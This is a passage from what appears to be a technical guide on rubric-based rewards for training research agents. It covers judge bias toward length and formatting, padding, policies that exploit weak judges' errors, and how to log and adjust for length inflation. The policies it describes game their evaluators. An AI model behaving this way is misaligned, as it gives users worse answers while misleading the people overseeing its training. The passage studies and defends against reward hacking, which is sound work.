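Researchers noticed these preferences soon after they began using language models as judges. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, took answers containing lists and added a reworded copy of each list. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded answer about nine times out of ten, and GPT-4 did so less than one time in ten. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained models on a reward based only on length and reproduced most of the improvement from a learned reward model. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that biasing less than 1% of the preference data towards a format was enough to give a reward model a strong preference for it. To correct for length bias, some benchmarks adopted length-controlled win rates, which estimate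 the result of a comparison if both answers were equally long.

It's unclear how far these findings apply to current judges reading research reports, because the models are several generations old and the texts were short. Answers in MT-Bench, the test set that Zheng and colleagues introduced, average 194 tokens, according to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The research reports in that paper's benchmark are about 50 times as long.

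*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the present case. Its benchmark contains 331 sets of two, three or four reports on the same question, and the judge has to pick the best report in each set without seeing the rubric. The correct choice is the report with the highest rubric score, after a check by annotators who have doctorates or are studying for them. The researchers attributed 7.70% of the errors made by three judges (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) to structural and length bias, meaning that the judge treated organization, length or visual formatting as depth.

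That percentage is a share of 52 wrong judgments on 20 hard cases that the researchers selected by hand, so it represents only four judgments. When they had a language model classify all the wrong judgments, the share was 5.5%. These judges were wrong on a little under a fifth of report pairs, so if the 5.5% share also applies to pairs, structure or length decided about one judgment in a hundred.

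This is probably an underestimate for training, because the researchers kept only reports whose lengths were within 10% of each other after removing web links. That gives a judge little opportunity to favor the longer report, whereas a policy's attempts during training can differ much more in length. The one example of the bias that the paper describes in detail seems to conflict with this rule. The judge preferred a 27 KB report with diagrams, code and many headings to a 6.2 KB report that cited the official specification. Links would have to make up nearly all of the difference for the pair to qualify. The paper is also inconsistent about this example. Its error table lists the short report as the better one, which fits a judge wrongly choosing the long one, but the appendix text says the reverse.

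The rate also varied around this average, depending on the judge and the kind of question. About 80% of the structure and length errors came from DeepSeek-V3. Together with a related category about breadth, structure and length errors made up about 19% of all errors on the Chinese-language general research questions, but less than 2% on the English-language scientific questions. A developer therefore can't assume that a low rate on one benchmark will hold for another judge or another set of questions.

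The largest category, at 63.5%, covers cases where the judge compared the reports on something the rubric doesn't measure. Some of these may be faults in the rubric. One example asked whether small language models can be trained with reinforcement learning or are better trained on a larger model's output. The rubric gave most weight to explaining why the second approach wins. All three judges instead preferred the report with more recent sources and concrete results, and a reader might reasonably agree with them. Other cases may involve surface features, such as dense figures that look like evidence, so the 7.70% doesn't capture every way presentation can influence a judge.

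Liu and colleagues also found that the order in which the judge saw the reports changed its accuracy by up to 7 percentage points. When judges rated each report separately, they mostly gave scores of 80 or 85, and their accuracy on pairs was on average 24.8 points lower than when they compared the two reports directly. An overall rating is therefore too coarse to detect the effect of padding. To learn whether a judge generally prefers a padded report or the original, it is better to have the judge choose between them twice, once in each order. The padding test on the training reward should still use the same judge and scoring procedure as training.

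Judges make many other errors on reports, which makes any one bias harder to isolate. Chen and colleagues compared judges with human experts on 200 Chinese-language research reports. GPT-5.2 matched the experts' preferences on 47% of pairs without a rubric and 71% with one. On another 640 reports in Chinese and English, the figures were 36% and 44%. The judge had to call ties where the experts did, so guessing wouldn't be expected to score 50%. The second set keeps the original documents' tables, figures and layout, while the first stores plain text. The sets also differ in their questions and annotators, so the lower accuracy may have nothing to do with formatting. The gain from a rubric suggests that specific criteria limit the effect of a judge's own preferences.

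### Length and score across finished reports

Many developers will first suspect that a judge favours length when they see a correlation between length and score. Knowing how long reports usually are helps in interpreting that correlation. *ResearchRubrics* evaluated three commercial agents on 101 questions, scoring their reports against its rubrics.

| Agent | Average words | Average tokens | Shortest to longest, in words | Rubric score |
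|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 7,519 | 12,153 | 2,909–14,640 | 67.7% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 6,270 | 10,170 | 1,328–18,824 | 66.4% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 1,829 | 3,664 | 128–7,352 | 56.6% |

These reports have between 1.6 and 2 tokens per word, so comparing one agent's words with another's tokens can make equally long reports seem very different in length. Length also depends on the questions. Most reports in *DeepResearch RewardBench* have between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, while the average is 10,131 in the larger of the two report sets that Chen and colleagues used. A few very long reports can also distort an average. The smaller set has an average of 18,013 tokens, but half of its reports have fewer than about 9,600.

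In the table, the agents rank in the same order by length and by score. This is weak evidence that the judge favours length, because the agents also differ in their models and search methods. For example, Gemini's reports average 111 citations, while Perplexity's average 31. A short report may score lower because the agent found less.

*ResearchRubrics* also compared reports by the same agent. The correlation between length and score was about 0.24 to 0.28 for Gemini and OpenAI, and lower for Perplexity. A correlation of 0.25 means that length accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. With 101 reports per agent, the 95% interval around 0.25 runs from about 0.06 to 0.42. The researchers attribute the correlation partly to longer reports containing more information and meeting more criteria, but say that length bias could also affect verdicts on single criteria. They conclude that only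 an experiment that varies length and holds the information constant could separate these two effects.

Using one agent removes the differences between agents, but each report then answers a different question. Broad questions need longer reports and may also be harder to answer well. If so, longer reports would tend to score lower because their questions are harder, which could hide a real preference for length. If the questions that need long reports instead have criteria that are easier to meet, the judge could appear to favour length when it doesn't.

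*DEER* found almost no relationship between a report's length and its score. Across 800 reports, 16 from different systems on each of 50 tasks, the correlation between word count and score was −0.02. The rank correlation was 0.10, which is statistically reliable with so many reports but very small. *DEER* also calculated the correlation separately for each task, which holds the question fixed, and 36 of the 50 were between −0.2 and 0.2. With only 16 reports per task, each of these correlations is imprecise, but there was no sign that strong positive and negative ones were canceling each other out.

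Yet this doesn't rule out a preference for length, because the 16 systems also differ in quality. Reasoning models scored higher on *DEER*'s quality measures without web search than with it. If the agents that searched also wrote longer reports, their lower quality could have offset a preference for length. *DEER*'s scoring also differs from a coverage reward. It applies the same 101 items to every report, many of them about how well the report does something, and the judge rates each item from 1 to 10. *ResearchRubrics* lists specific contents for each question, and a longer report has more chances to match them. Both results may be correct for their own kind of rubric, but the *ResearchRubrics* result is closer to what a policy would face under a coverage reward.

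A third comparison is between DR Tulu and OpenAI Deep Research. In the results that Shao and colleagues published, DR Tulu's reports were on average less than a third as long, but the two agents' rubric scores were close, at 92.4 and 91.5. A report can therefore score highly without being long. But the comparison can't show how the judge would have scored a longer version of DR Tulu's report. Both scores were also above 90, which left little room for extra length to raise them.

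A developer can get a more informative correlation between length and score from reports that the policy has already written. Comparing several attempts at the same question by the same version of the policy keeps the question, rubric and model constant. Subtracting each question's average length and average score before calculating the correlation removes the differences between questions. Mahmoud and colleagues did this for 500 medical questions, using answers from eight points in training, and split the criteria by type.

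| Criteria | Correlation with answer length |
|---|---|
| All presence criteria | 0.53 |
| Safety disclaimers | 0.42 |
| Specific statements | 0.37 |
| Lists of items | 0.32 |
| Topic mentions | 0.30 |
| Style | 0.11 |
| All absence criteria | −0.01 |

If the judge simply favored long answers, it should have become more generous on every type of criterion as answers grew. Instead, longer answers scored better mainly on criteria that added text can meet, and scored no differently on avoiding faults. This pattern fits longer answers meeting more criteria better than it fits a general preference for length, but it isn't proof. Longer answers may have contained more faults while the judge became more forgiving, and the two effects could have canceled out. Length and scores on the criteria that added text can meet also both rose during training, which would produce some correlation even if neither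 caused the other. Comparing attempts from a single point in training avoids this problem. If longer answers get better verdicts there even on criteria that extra text can't help meet, the padding test is the next thing to run.

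## Track length and quality during training

The checks described so far only estimate what a policy might learn from a reward, so a developer also has to read and measure the policy's reports during training. The training reward can't replace this. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score peaked at or just before the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). But in the two runs with the weak judge, the stronger judges' scores had already peaked partway through and begun to fall.

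### Longer answers that met more criteria

The most detailed measurements come from the medical run with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for five passes over 12,519 medical questions. On 500 test questions, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters (roughly 350 to 950 words). The share of criteria that the answers met, weighted by importance, changed as follows.

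| Type of criterion | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimers | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Topic mentions | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists of items | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Specific statements | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Style | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence criteria** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Correctness | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoiding forbidden content | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

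Disclaimers and topic mentions, which take little knowledge to write, improved most, but the policy also learned to state more of the facts the rubrics required. Specific statements carry about half the weight, so their smaller gain still accounts for nearly half of the rise in the total score. The two-point fall on absence criteria is small enough to treat as no change, especially since the researchers ran each configuration only once.

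GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On 304 of the 432 questions without ties, the majority chose the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it. The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

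| Rating without the rubric | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rating instructions probably made the reversal larger, because they required judges to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A judge with no guidance on length might have rated the trained model higher. All three judges still agreed on the direction of the overall change, which ranged from −0.74 to −1.39.

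The factual correctness scale counts errors, with one or two minor errors earning a 5 and three or four errors earning a 3, so the score can fall because answers make more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model extract the factual claims from answers to 200 questions at eight checkpoints, and both the total and the number of incorrect claims rose. For the same question, answers that met more presence criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01). The extra errors may therefore come mostly from the extra claims. At an error rate of 10%, an answer with 20 claims has 2 errors on average and one with 55 claims has 5 or 6, so the reader has more errors to catch even though the model is no less reliable per claim.

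Longer answers did not always lose more quality. The table compares all four runs. Its overall ratings appear to come from GPT-5.4 alone, which would explain why the medical figure differs slightly from the −1.02 above.

| Run | Growth in answer length | Change in overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong judge | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, weak judge | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
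| Science, strong judge | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

Within each subject, the run whose answers grew more also lost more quality. But the science run with the weak judge lost more quality than the medical run with the strong judge, even though its answers grew less, so length alone can't predict the loss. The study's limit of 2,000 tokens per answer may also have restricted growth in the medical run with the weak judge, since four times the original length is around 8,500 characters, which is close to that limit. A length curve that flattens near a limit isn't evidence that answers would have stopped growing without it.

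On HealthBench questions, which the policy hadn't trained on, answers from the strong medical run grew by a factor of only 1.7. The reversal was also weaker, with judges who didn't have the rubric preferring the untrained model on 57% of non-tied questions, compared with 82% on the researchers' own test questions. The overall rating fell by 0.24. Answer length can also be tracked across these checkpoints.

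| Training step | Average characters | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,067 | 0.212 |
| 75 | 2,692 | 0.252 |
| 225 | 3,126 | 0.293 |
| 375 | 3,400 | 0.314 |
| Final | 3,444 | 0.308 |

Length and score rise quickly, then flatten at about the same time. A policy could produce these curves by learning to add useful content or by padding, so a developer who plots only length and rubric score can't tell which is happening.

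### Higher coverage and worse medical decisions

A second experiment adds a measure that was not used in training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions for 300 steps, repeated the run with three random seeds, and scored the answers to HealthBench questions in two ways. The coverage score uses criteria written for each question, much like those used in training. The other score uses criteria that practicing physicians agreed on, which test whether the answer makes the right decision for the particular person. One of these criteria is that an emergency referral must be clear and not buried in text.

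The average answer grew from 3,000 to 11,700 characters. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the held-out physician criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. For a model twice the size, that score fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The training reward deducted points from answers longer than 4,096 tokens, but 11,700 characters is about 2,900 tokens, so the penalty probably never applied to most answers.

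One of the test questions is just "My baby has a fever." Two physician criteria apply. The answer must recommend care with enough urgency, without alarming the parent or hiding the referral in a long or indirect passage. It must also either ask for the missing facts that decide whether this is an emergency, such as the baby's age, or explain what to do in each likely situation. The trained policy wrote 10,890 characters, about 1,800 words, and the judge marked both criteria as unmet. A short reply that asked the baby's age and said when to go to hospital could have met both.

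DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both measures, so general harshness or leniency can't explain why the scores moved in opposite directions. The exact size of the fall is less certain. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with physicians' verdicts is 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician's agreement with colleagues. The choice of judge also matters a great deal when monitoring a run.

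| Judge | Change in coverage | Change on physician criteria |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +5.5 | −28.1 |
| Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge | +17.7 | −8.2 |

A developer who monitored this run with Doubao-lite would have seen a large gain with a modest downside, but scores from an unrelated judge would have made the run look like a failure. Before training, Doubao-lite passed the answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on 27.5% of the physician criteria. This share rose to between 44% and 46% after training, which suggests that the policy had learned to write what judges in Doubao-lite's family accept.

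Much of the loss in quality came early in training. The researchers retrained the models, saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and scored each one on 300 questions. The score on physician criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and reached 23.8 at step 300, so more than 60% of the fall happened in the first sixth of training. Length also seems to grow early. In the HealthBench curve above, about 45% of the growth came in the first 75 steps of a run of roughly 475. A developer who first looks at the reports halfway through training may find most of the change has already happened.

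Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to faults that the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to additive scoring and tests that claim by grouping criteria. The disagreement matters less for monitoring, because both explanations predict that coverage will rise while other measures fall.

### When judges without a rubric disagree

The result of using rubric-free comparisons to check for this problem can depend on the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran these comparisons in four domains with two judges, showing each pair of answers in both orders and excluding ties and inconsistent choices. The last column gives the average change on four general criteria: whether the answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, avoids repetition and unhelpful material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

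| Domain | Preferred the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Preferred the untrained model, GPT-5.6-luna | Change on general criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

Training on a coverage reward doesn't always make answers worse. On writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained policy's answers, which also improved on the general criteria.

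Science is the closest of these domains to research reports, because its test questions ask for surveys of scholarly literature. The trained policy's coverage there rose from 51.8 to 62.9, but the two judges had opposite preferences between its answers and the untrained model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's answers in 262 of 300 pairs, but when it checked those answers for redundancy alone, at most 1% passed, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's. It seems that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the added completeness more weight than the repetition, and GPT-5.6-luna gave it less.

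Whether a longer report is better can depend on the reader. Someone compiling a literature review may gladly accept repetition if the report includes a study that a shorter one missed, but a council choosing a bus may not. Asking only which report is better doesn't show this trade-off, so the developer should also ask separately about redundancy and depth.

### From single answers to research reports

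Both experiments trained models to write single answers without searching. An average answer of 11,700 characters is about 1,950 words, while the longest-writing commercial research agents in the previous section average more than 6,000 words per report. People who ask for a research report expect some length, and a search can give an agent real material to fill it with, so the same reward might do less harm to reports. It might do more harm if judges accept more loose matches in longer text. The medical results are a good reason to monitor a research agent, but we can't use them to predict how much its reports will grow.

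A length curve from a research agent is also harder to interpret, because it may count text that the policy didn't write. Shao and colleagues limited each DR Tulu response to 16,384 tokens during training, and the limit appears to include the text that search tools return. Together with the prompt limit of 2,048 tokens, it adds up to 18,432, and the training code accepts sequences of at most 18,500 tokens, which leaves almost no room for tool output anywhere else. The training update ignores the tool output, but a simple count of response tokens would still include it.

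Total response length can stay flat while the report grows. Suppose a response at the start of training has 9,000 tokens of search results, 1,500 of reasoning and 1,500 of report. If a later response has 6,000 tokens of search results, 1,500 of reasoning and 4,500 of report, the total is still 12,000, but the report has tripled. The total could also fall while the report grows, or rise only because the agent has started to open longer web pages. A longer report also leaves less room for research under any shared limit. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* describes fixed budgets for tool calls and total tokens, so StepFun's agent has a similar problem.

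DR Tulu's benchmark scores are more encouraging than the medical results. Its average over four long-form benchmarks rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 59.6 after 1,000 steps and 65.6 at the end of the 4,000-step run. On DeepResearchBench, one of the four, its score rose from 39.0 to 45.4. That benchmark grades insight and readability as well as comprehensiveness and instruction-following, so an agent trained on a coverage reward can improve on measures beyond its own rubrics. But the DeepResearchBench score averages the four qualities, so it could rise on comprehensiveness while readability fell. Developers should therefore plot each quality separately when monitoring training.

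Averages over several benchmarks can mislead in the same way. In a shorter test with fixed rubrics, Shao and colleagues trained an earlier version for 500 steps on questions about scientific literature. The average rose by 2 points, nearly all from the one benchmark on the same kind of question, which rose from 73.4 to 82.8. HealthBench and DeepResearchBench hardly changed, and ResearchQA, another set of scholarly questions, fell from 68.6 to 66.9.

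The main run also shows that a quality can decline after its reward stops. Shao and colleagues turned off the reward for good citations after 650 steps because it had stopped improving results and was slowing training. Citation quality later dropped, so they turned the reward back on for the last 650 steps. They could do this only because they were still measuring citations. Developers have even more reason to measure conciseness, depth and relevance, which may never have had a reward of their own.

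### What to log at each checkpoint

The procedure below combines the measures that separated better answers from longer ones in these experiments. Its value for research reports is unproven.

Before training, the developer sets aside about 200 questions and saves the starting policy's reports on them. If the policy will first learn from example reports, the developer should save these reports after that stage, since the examples may already have changed how long its reports are. Every later checkpoint answers the same questions with the same settings. Fixed questions matter because, when Mahmoud and colleagues pooled different questions, differences in difficulty hid the link between meeting more criteria and making more incorrect claims.

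| What to log | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Report length | Count only the final report, and log reasoning and tool output separately |
| Reports near the token limit | Record the share that reach 90% of it |
| Claims | Have a model list the distinct claims, then check a sample against the cited sources |
| Headings, lists and tables | Count them, and divide the report's words by its headings |
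| Score by type of criterion | Use the labels from the weight audit, with presence and absence criteria on separate lines, and coverage and quality criteria too |
| Score from a second judge | Rescore the same criteria with a model from another family |
| Held-out criteria | Write a few that apply to every question, and keep them out of the reward |
| Rubric-free comparison | Compare each report with the starting policy's, in both orders, using two judges |

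Average length can hide a group of very long reports, so it helps to log the median and 90th-percentile lengths too. For claims, the log should show the total, the number that are wrong and the share that are wrong, because the number of wrong claims can rise while their share stays level. Repeated claims should count once. If reports get 50% longer but contain only 10% more distinct claims, the added text is probably repetition or explanation, and a person can tell which by reading a few examples.

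The held-out criteria should describe what the reader needs from the report. For the bus question, they could require that the recommendation appears in the first paragraph, that the report applies its figures to the city's own routes, and that every section is relevant to the decision. Versions of these that fit any question would resemble the physician criteria in the medical experiment. Held-out criteria stop being an independent check once the policy trains on them.

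Length, headings and rubric scores take little compute to measure, so they can be logged every 10 steps at the start, when the medical models changed fastest, and every 25 or 50 steps after that. Claim checks and rubric-free comparisons take more compute, so they can wait for every 50 steps or for a sudden change in one of the first three measures. With 200 questions, the 95% interval around an even split is about 7 points either way, so a 54% preference does not show improvement.

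Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the developer calculates how much less likely the policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. A small gap means that even without the rubric, the policy writes almost as if it had seen it. In each run, this measure correlated with the stronger judges' rubric score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and it stalled or reversed in the runs with the weak judge. It can reveal undeserved credit from the judge, but not inflation that the rubric itself rewards. In the medical run with the strong judge, it kept improving until near the end, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

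### Combinations that signal inflation

The developer has to read the measures together to identify inflation, because useful reports can also become longer, gain headings and meet more criteria.

| What changes | What it probably means |
|---|---|
| The report grows, presence criteria improve, and held-out criteria and rubric-free comparisons improve too | The extra text is useful |
| The report grows and presence criteria improve, while held-out criteria or rubric-free comparisons get worse | Length inflation |
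| Headings increase, words per heading fall, and coverage criteria improve while quality criteria don't | Superficial breadth, even if the report is no longer than before |
| The training judge's score rises and the second judge's score doesn't | The policy is exploiting the judge's errors |
| Total length stays level while the report grows and tool output shrinks | Writing is replacing research |
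| The two rubric-free judges disagree | People need to read a sample and decide whether the added coverage is worth the length |

Several of these can happen in the same run. In the medical run with the weak judge, the policy exploited the judge's errors while its answers grew fourfold. Switching to the strong judge would have fixed only part of the problem, because answers still grew 2.8-fold with it.

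An invented log for a research agent shows how the reading works. It covers 200 questions, and the last row leaves out ties.

| | Step 0 | Step 50 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median words in the report | 1,800 | 2,600 | 4,900 |
| Headings | 9 | 16 | 34 |
| Words per heading | 200 | 163 | 144 |
| Presence criteria met | 41% | 52% | 63% |
| Held-out criteria met | 48% | 49% | 41% |
| Preferred to the step 0 report, without the rubric | – | 54% | 38% |

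At step 50, the reports are 44% longer and meet more presence criteria, but the held-out criteria and the comparisons show no clear change. The extra 800 words have not measurably hurt the reports, but may not have improved them either. A person should read some of these reports before training continues, starting with those that grew most. By step 200, the reports meet still more presence criteria, and the training reward would have risen throughout. However, they meet readers' needs less well, and judges without the rubric clearly prefer the starting policy's reports.

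The developer should stop at that point, go back to the checkpoint at step 50 and change the reward before continuing. But waiting for the rubric-free preference to fall below 50% can mean acting too late, because a policy that improves a great deal by step 100 and then starts to pad may still beat the starting policy at step 200. Comparing each new checkpoint with both the starting policy and the best earlier checkpoint would reveal that decline sooner.

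## Adjust the score for length

A developer who sees length inflation in the logs can lower the score for longer reports. Ryu and colleagues likened a coverage reward to recall, which search researchers usually pair with precision, the share of returned material that is relevant. Length is a convenient substitute for precision because a program can measure it without a judge. But a character count doesn't distinguish explanation from padding, so any rule based on it may remove text the reader needs.

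### A length allowance for each fact

In the early 2000s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) needed a way to score systems that answered questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" with a list of text fragments. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a pilot with 25 questions and eight sets of responses. Human assessors listed the facts that an answer could contain, marked some as vital, and checked which facts each response included. Under recall alone, a system could have earned a perfect score by returning the entire document collection. Measuring precision would have meant counting every fact in a response, which the assessors found too difficult, so Voorhees used length as a crude approximation.

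Suppose a response contains $v$ of the $V$ vital facts and $m$ minor ones, in $L$ characters without spaces. Its scores are

$$R=\frac{v}{V},\qquad P=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{100\,(v+m)}{L}\right),\qquad F_\beta=\frac{(\beta^2+1)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}$$

Each matched fact adds 100 characters to a response's length allowance. A response within its allowance has a precision of 1, and a longer one has a precision equal to the allowance divided by its length. Minor facts add to the allowance but not to recall. The parameter β sets how much more recall counts than precision. The pilot set β to 5, which Voorhees calls arbitrary. According to Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, NIST then adopted the method for TREC, its evaluation series for search systems, and set β to 3.

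The choice of β can decide which answer wins. In this invented case there are ten vital facts.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vital facts | 6 | 8 |
| Minor facts | 2 | 2 |
| Length in characters | 800 | 4,000 |
| Allowance in characters | 800 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.25 |
| Recall | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score with β = 1 | **0.75** | 0.38 |
| Score with β = 3 | 0.625 | **0.656** |
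| Score with β = 5 | 0.609 | **0.738** |

The two answers tie when β is about 2.7. With β = 3, the long answer could grow to 4,750 characters before it scored lower than the short one. The developer therefore has to decide how much extra reading two more vital facts are worth, and set β to reflect that decision. The margin at β = 3 is also small. An analysis of the 2003 results found that two systems had to differ by 0.1 over 50 questions before the difference was reliable.

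The pilot suggests that β shouldn't be set too low. Its assessors gave the best overall ratings to two systems whose responses averaged 936 and 1,121 characters, and the worst to two that averaged 85 and 34. With β = 5, the formula also ranked the assessors' two favorites highest. With a lower β, which gives precision more weight, a system that averaged 165 characters ranked first. However, the assessors weren't simply rewarding length, because they ranked the system with the longest responses, which averaged 1,237 characters, only in the middle.

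The rule allows about 100 characters per fact, which is reasonable for a date or an occupation but not for an explanation. The earlier passage about the bus's cabin heater has about 330 characters without spaces. If the rubric lists the effect of cold weather as one fact, the passage exceeds its allowance by about 230 characters, while "Range falls 30% at −10 °C" fits easily. If the rubric lists the cause, the mild-day range, the winter range and the remedy separately, the allowance is 400 characters and the passage fits. A per-fact allowance is safer when the rubric breaks explanations into their parts.

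### Two corrections from 2024

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, limited how many facts could earn credit. Their score, F1@K, combines two quantities. For an answer with $S$ supported and $N$ unsupported facts, they are

$$P=\frac{S}{S+N},\qquad R_K=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{S}{K}\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

An answer with no supported facts scores 0. With K = 10, an answer with ten supported facts and no unsupported ones scores 1, and ten more supported facts don't change the score. If two of those ten extra facts are unsupported, the score falls to 0.95. The formula assumes that the reader wants about K facts and values them equally. It also has no term for text that makes no factual claim, so a policy could pad with general remarks without lowering its score.

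Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, instead corrected the results of comparisons between answers. They fitted a regression that predicts which answer the judge will prefer. Leaving out a term for the difficulty of each question, it has the form

$$\Pr(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\!\left(\theta_A-\theta_B+\phi\,\tanh\frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{s}\right)$$

Here θ stands for a model's quality, ℓ for the length of its answer and $s$ for the typical difference in length, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Setting the length term to zero gives the estimated result for equally long answers. This assumes that the regression can separate length from quality, which is difficult if the better model writes longer answers for good reasons. The method also corrects a win rate over many questions, but a training reward needs a score for each report.

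### OpenAI's adjustment for HealthBench

OpenAI now reports length-adjusted scores, which are scores corrected so that extra length alone does not raise them, for HealthBench and three related tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that a model could use longer answers to gain points without becoming more useful. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which applies the same adjustment to another model, writes it as

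$$s_{\text{adj}}=s-c\,(\ell-2000)$$

where $s$ is the rubric score from 0 to 1, ℓ is the length of the final answer in characters, and $c$ is the slope. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points and a shorter one gains them. OpenAI estimated the slopes by running several of its models at different verbosity settings.

A developer can't reuse the length deduction from another rubric, because the deductions vary widely. On a 100-point scale, the deduction for every 500 extra characters is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own uses, and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus, which uses the criteria that physicians agreed on. The Hard deduction is almost 20 times the Consensus deduction, perhaps partly because OpenAI's models already score about 95 on Consensus, so longer answers can't raise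 the score much.

The adjustment makes a large difference to HealthBench scores.

| Model | Average characters | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |

Adjusting for length drops GPT-5.1 from first place to last, but it does not always cancel a gain that comes with longer answers. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5 wrote about 500 characters more than GPT-5.4. It scored 5.3 points higher before the adjustment and 3.7 points higher after.

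The adjustment can also change the order of models from different companies. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B scores 25.25 after the adjustment and GPT-5.6-sol scores 41.21. *KMed-31B Technical Report* gives their average answer lengths as roughly 4,100 and 1,700 characters, which implies unadjusted scores of about 42 and 39, so KMed-31B would have been slightly ahead. KMed-31B's developers did not explicitly limit answer length during post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text.

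An adjusted score can look more objective than it is. A higher verbosity setting changes what a model writes as well as how much. The longer answer may include a warning sign that the shorter one left out, and the slope counts the points for that warning sign as an effect of length. The adjustment therefore deducts points for each extra character, and a longer answer scores higher only if its extra text adds more points than OpenAI's models typically gained by being more verbose. The earlier padding test gives a different slope, for text that adds no content. If padding alone doesn't raise the score, the judge has no direct preference for length to correct, and the size of the deduction is a decision about how much to value the reader's time.

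The adjustment also treats every extra character as worth the same, and one system's results suggest otherwise. *MDIA* (2026) describes a group of cooperating models that answers medical questions. Across 525 of its answers to HealthBench Professional, the average rubric score was 47 for answers under 2,000 characters, 68 for 2,000 to 3,000, and 71 for 4,000 to 5,000. Most of the difference is between the first two groups, and the shortest answers tended to leave out required items. The questions may also have differed between groups, so the figures don't show that adding text would have raised a short answer's score. At the midpoint of each range, the adjustment would lower 68 to 66.5 and 71 to 63.7, reversing the order of the two longer groups.

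*MDIA* responded by instructing its system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and never exceed 4,000. Average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. At OpenAI's slope, that reduction would raise the adjusted score by 4.7 points if the unadjusted score stayed the same. *MDIA* calls the outcome a split result and interprets it as a sign of how sensitive graders are to concise and elaborated answers.

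In *MindEval* (2025), a benchmark of mental health support conversations, the instructions require the judge to lower every rating if more than 10% of the model's turns have over four sentences. When the researchers also told the models to be less verbose, the scores returned to nearly the same pattern as without the rule. An instruction can therefore reduce some excess length, and a developer can try one before changing the reward. But a length rule in the judge's instructions affects the verdict on every criterion, so the developer can't tell whether a report lost points for its content or its length. Deducting points for length separately lets the developer see the effect of each.

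An adjusted score is also useful for monitoring. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, adjusting with OpenAI's slope would reduce the trained policy's gain on HealthBench from 9.6 points to 1.4. The slope comes from other models and another judge, so the exact figure means little, but a gain that nearly disappears after adjustment is a good reason to read the answers. For research reports, the developer would have to estimate a new slope, because OpenAI's would deduct over 200 points from a 6,000-word report (about 36,000 characters), and the maximum score is 100.

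### Length penalties during training

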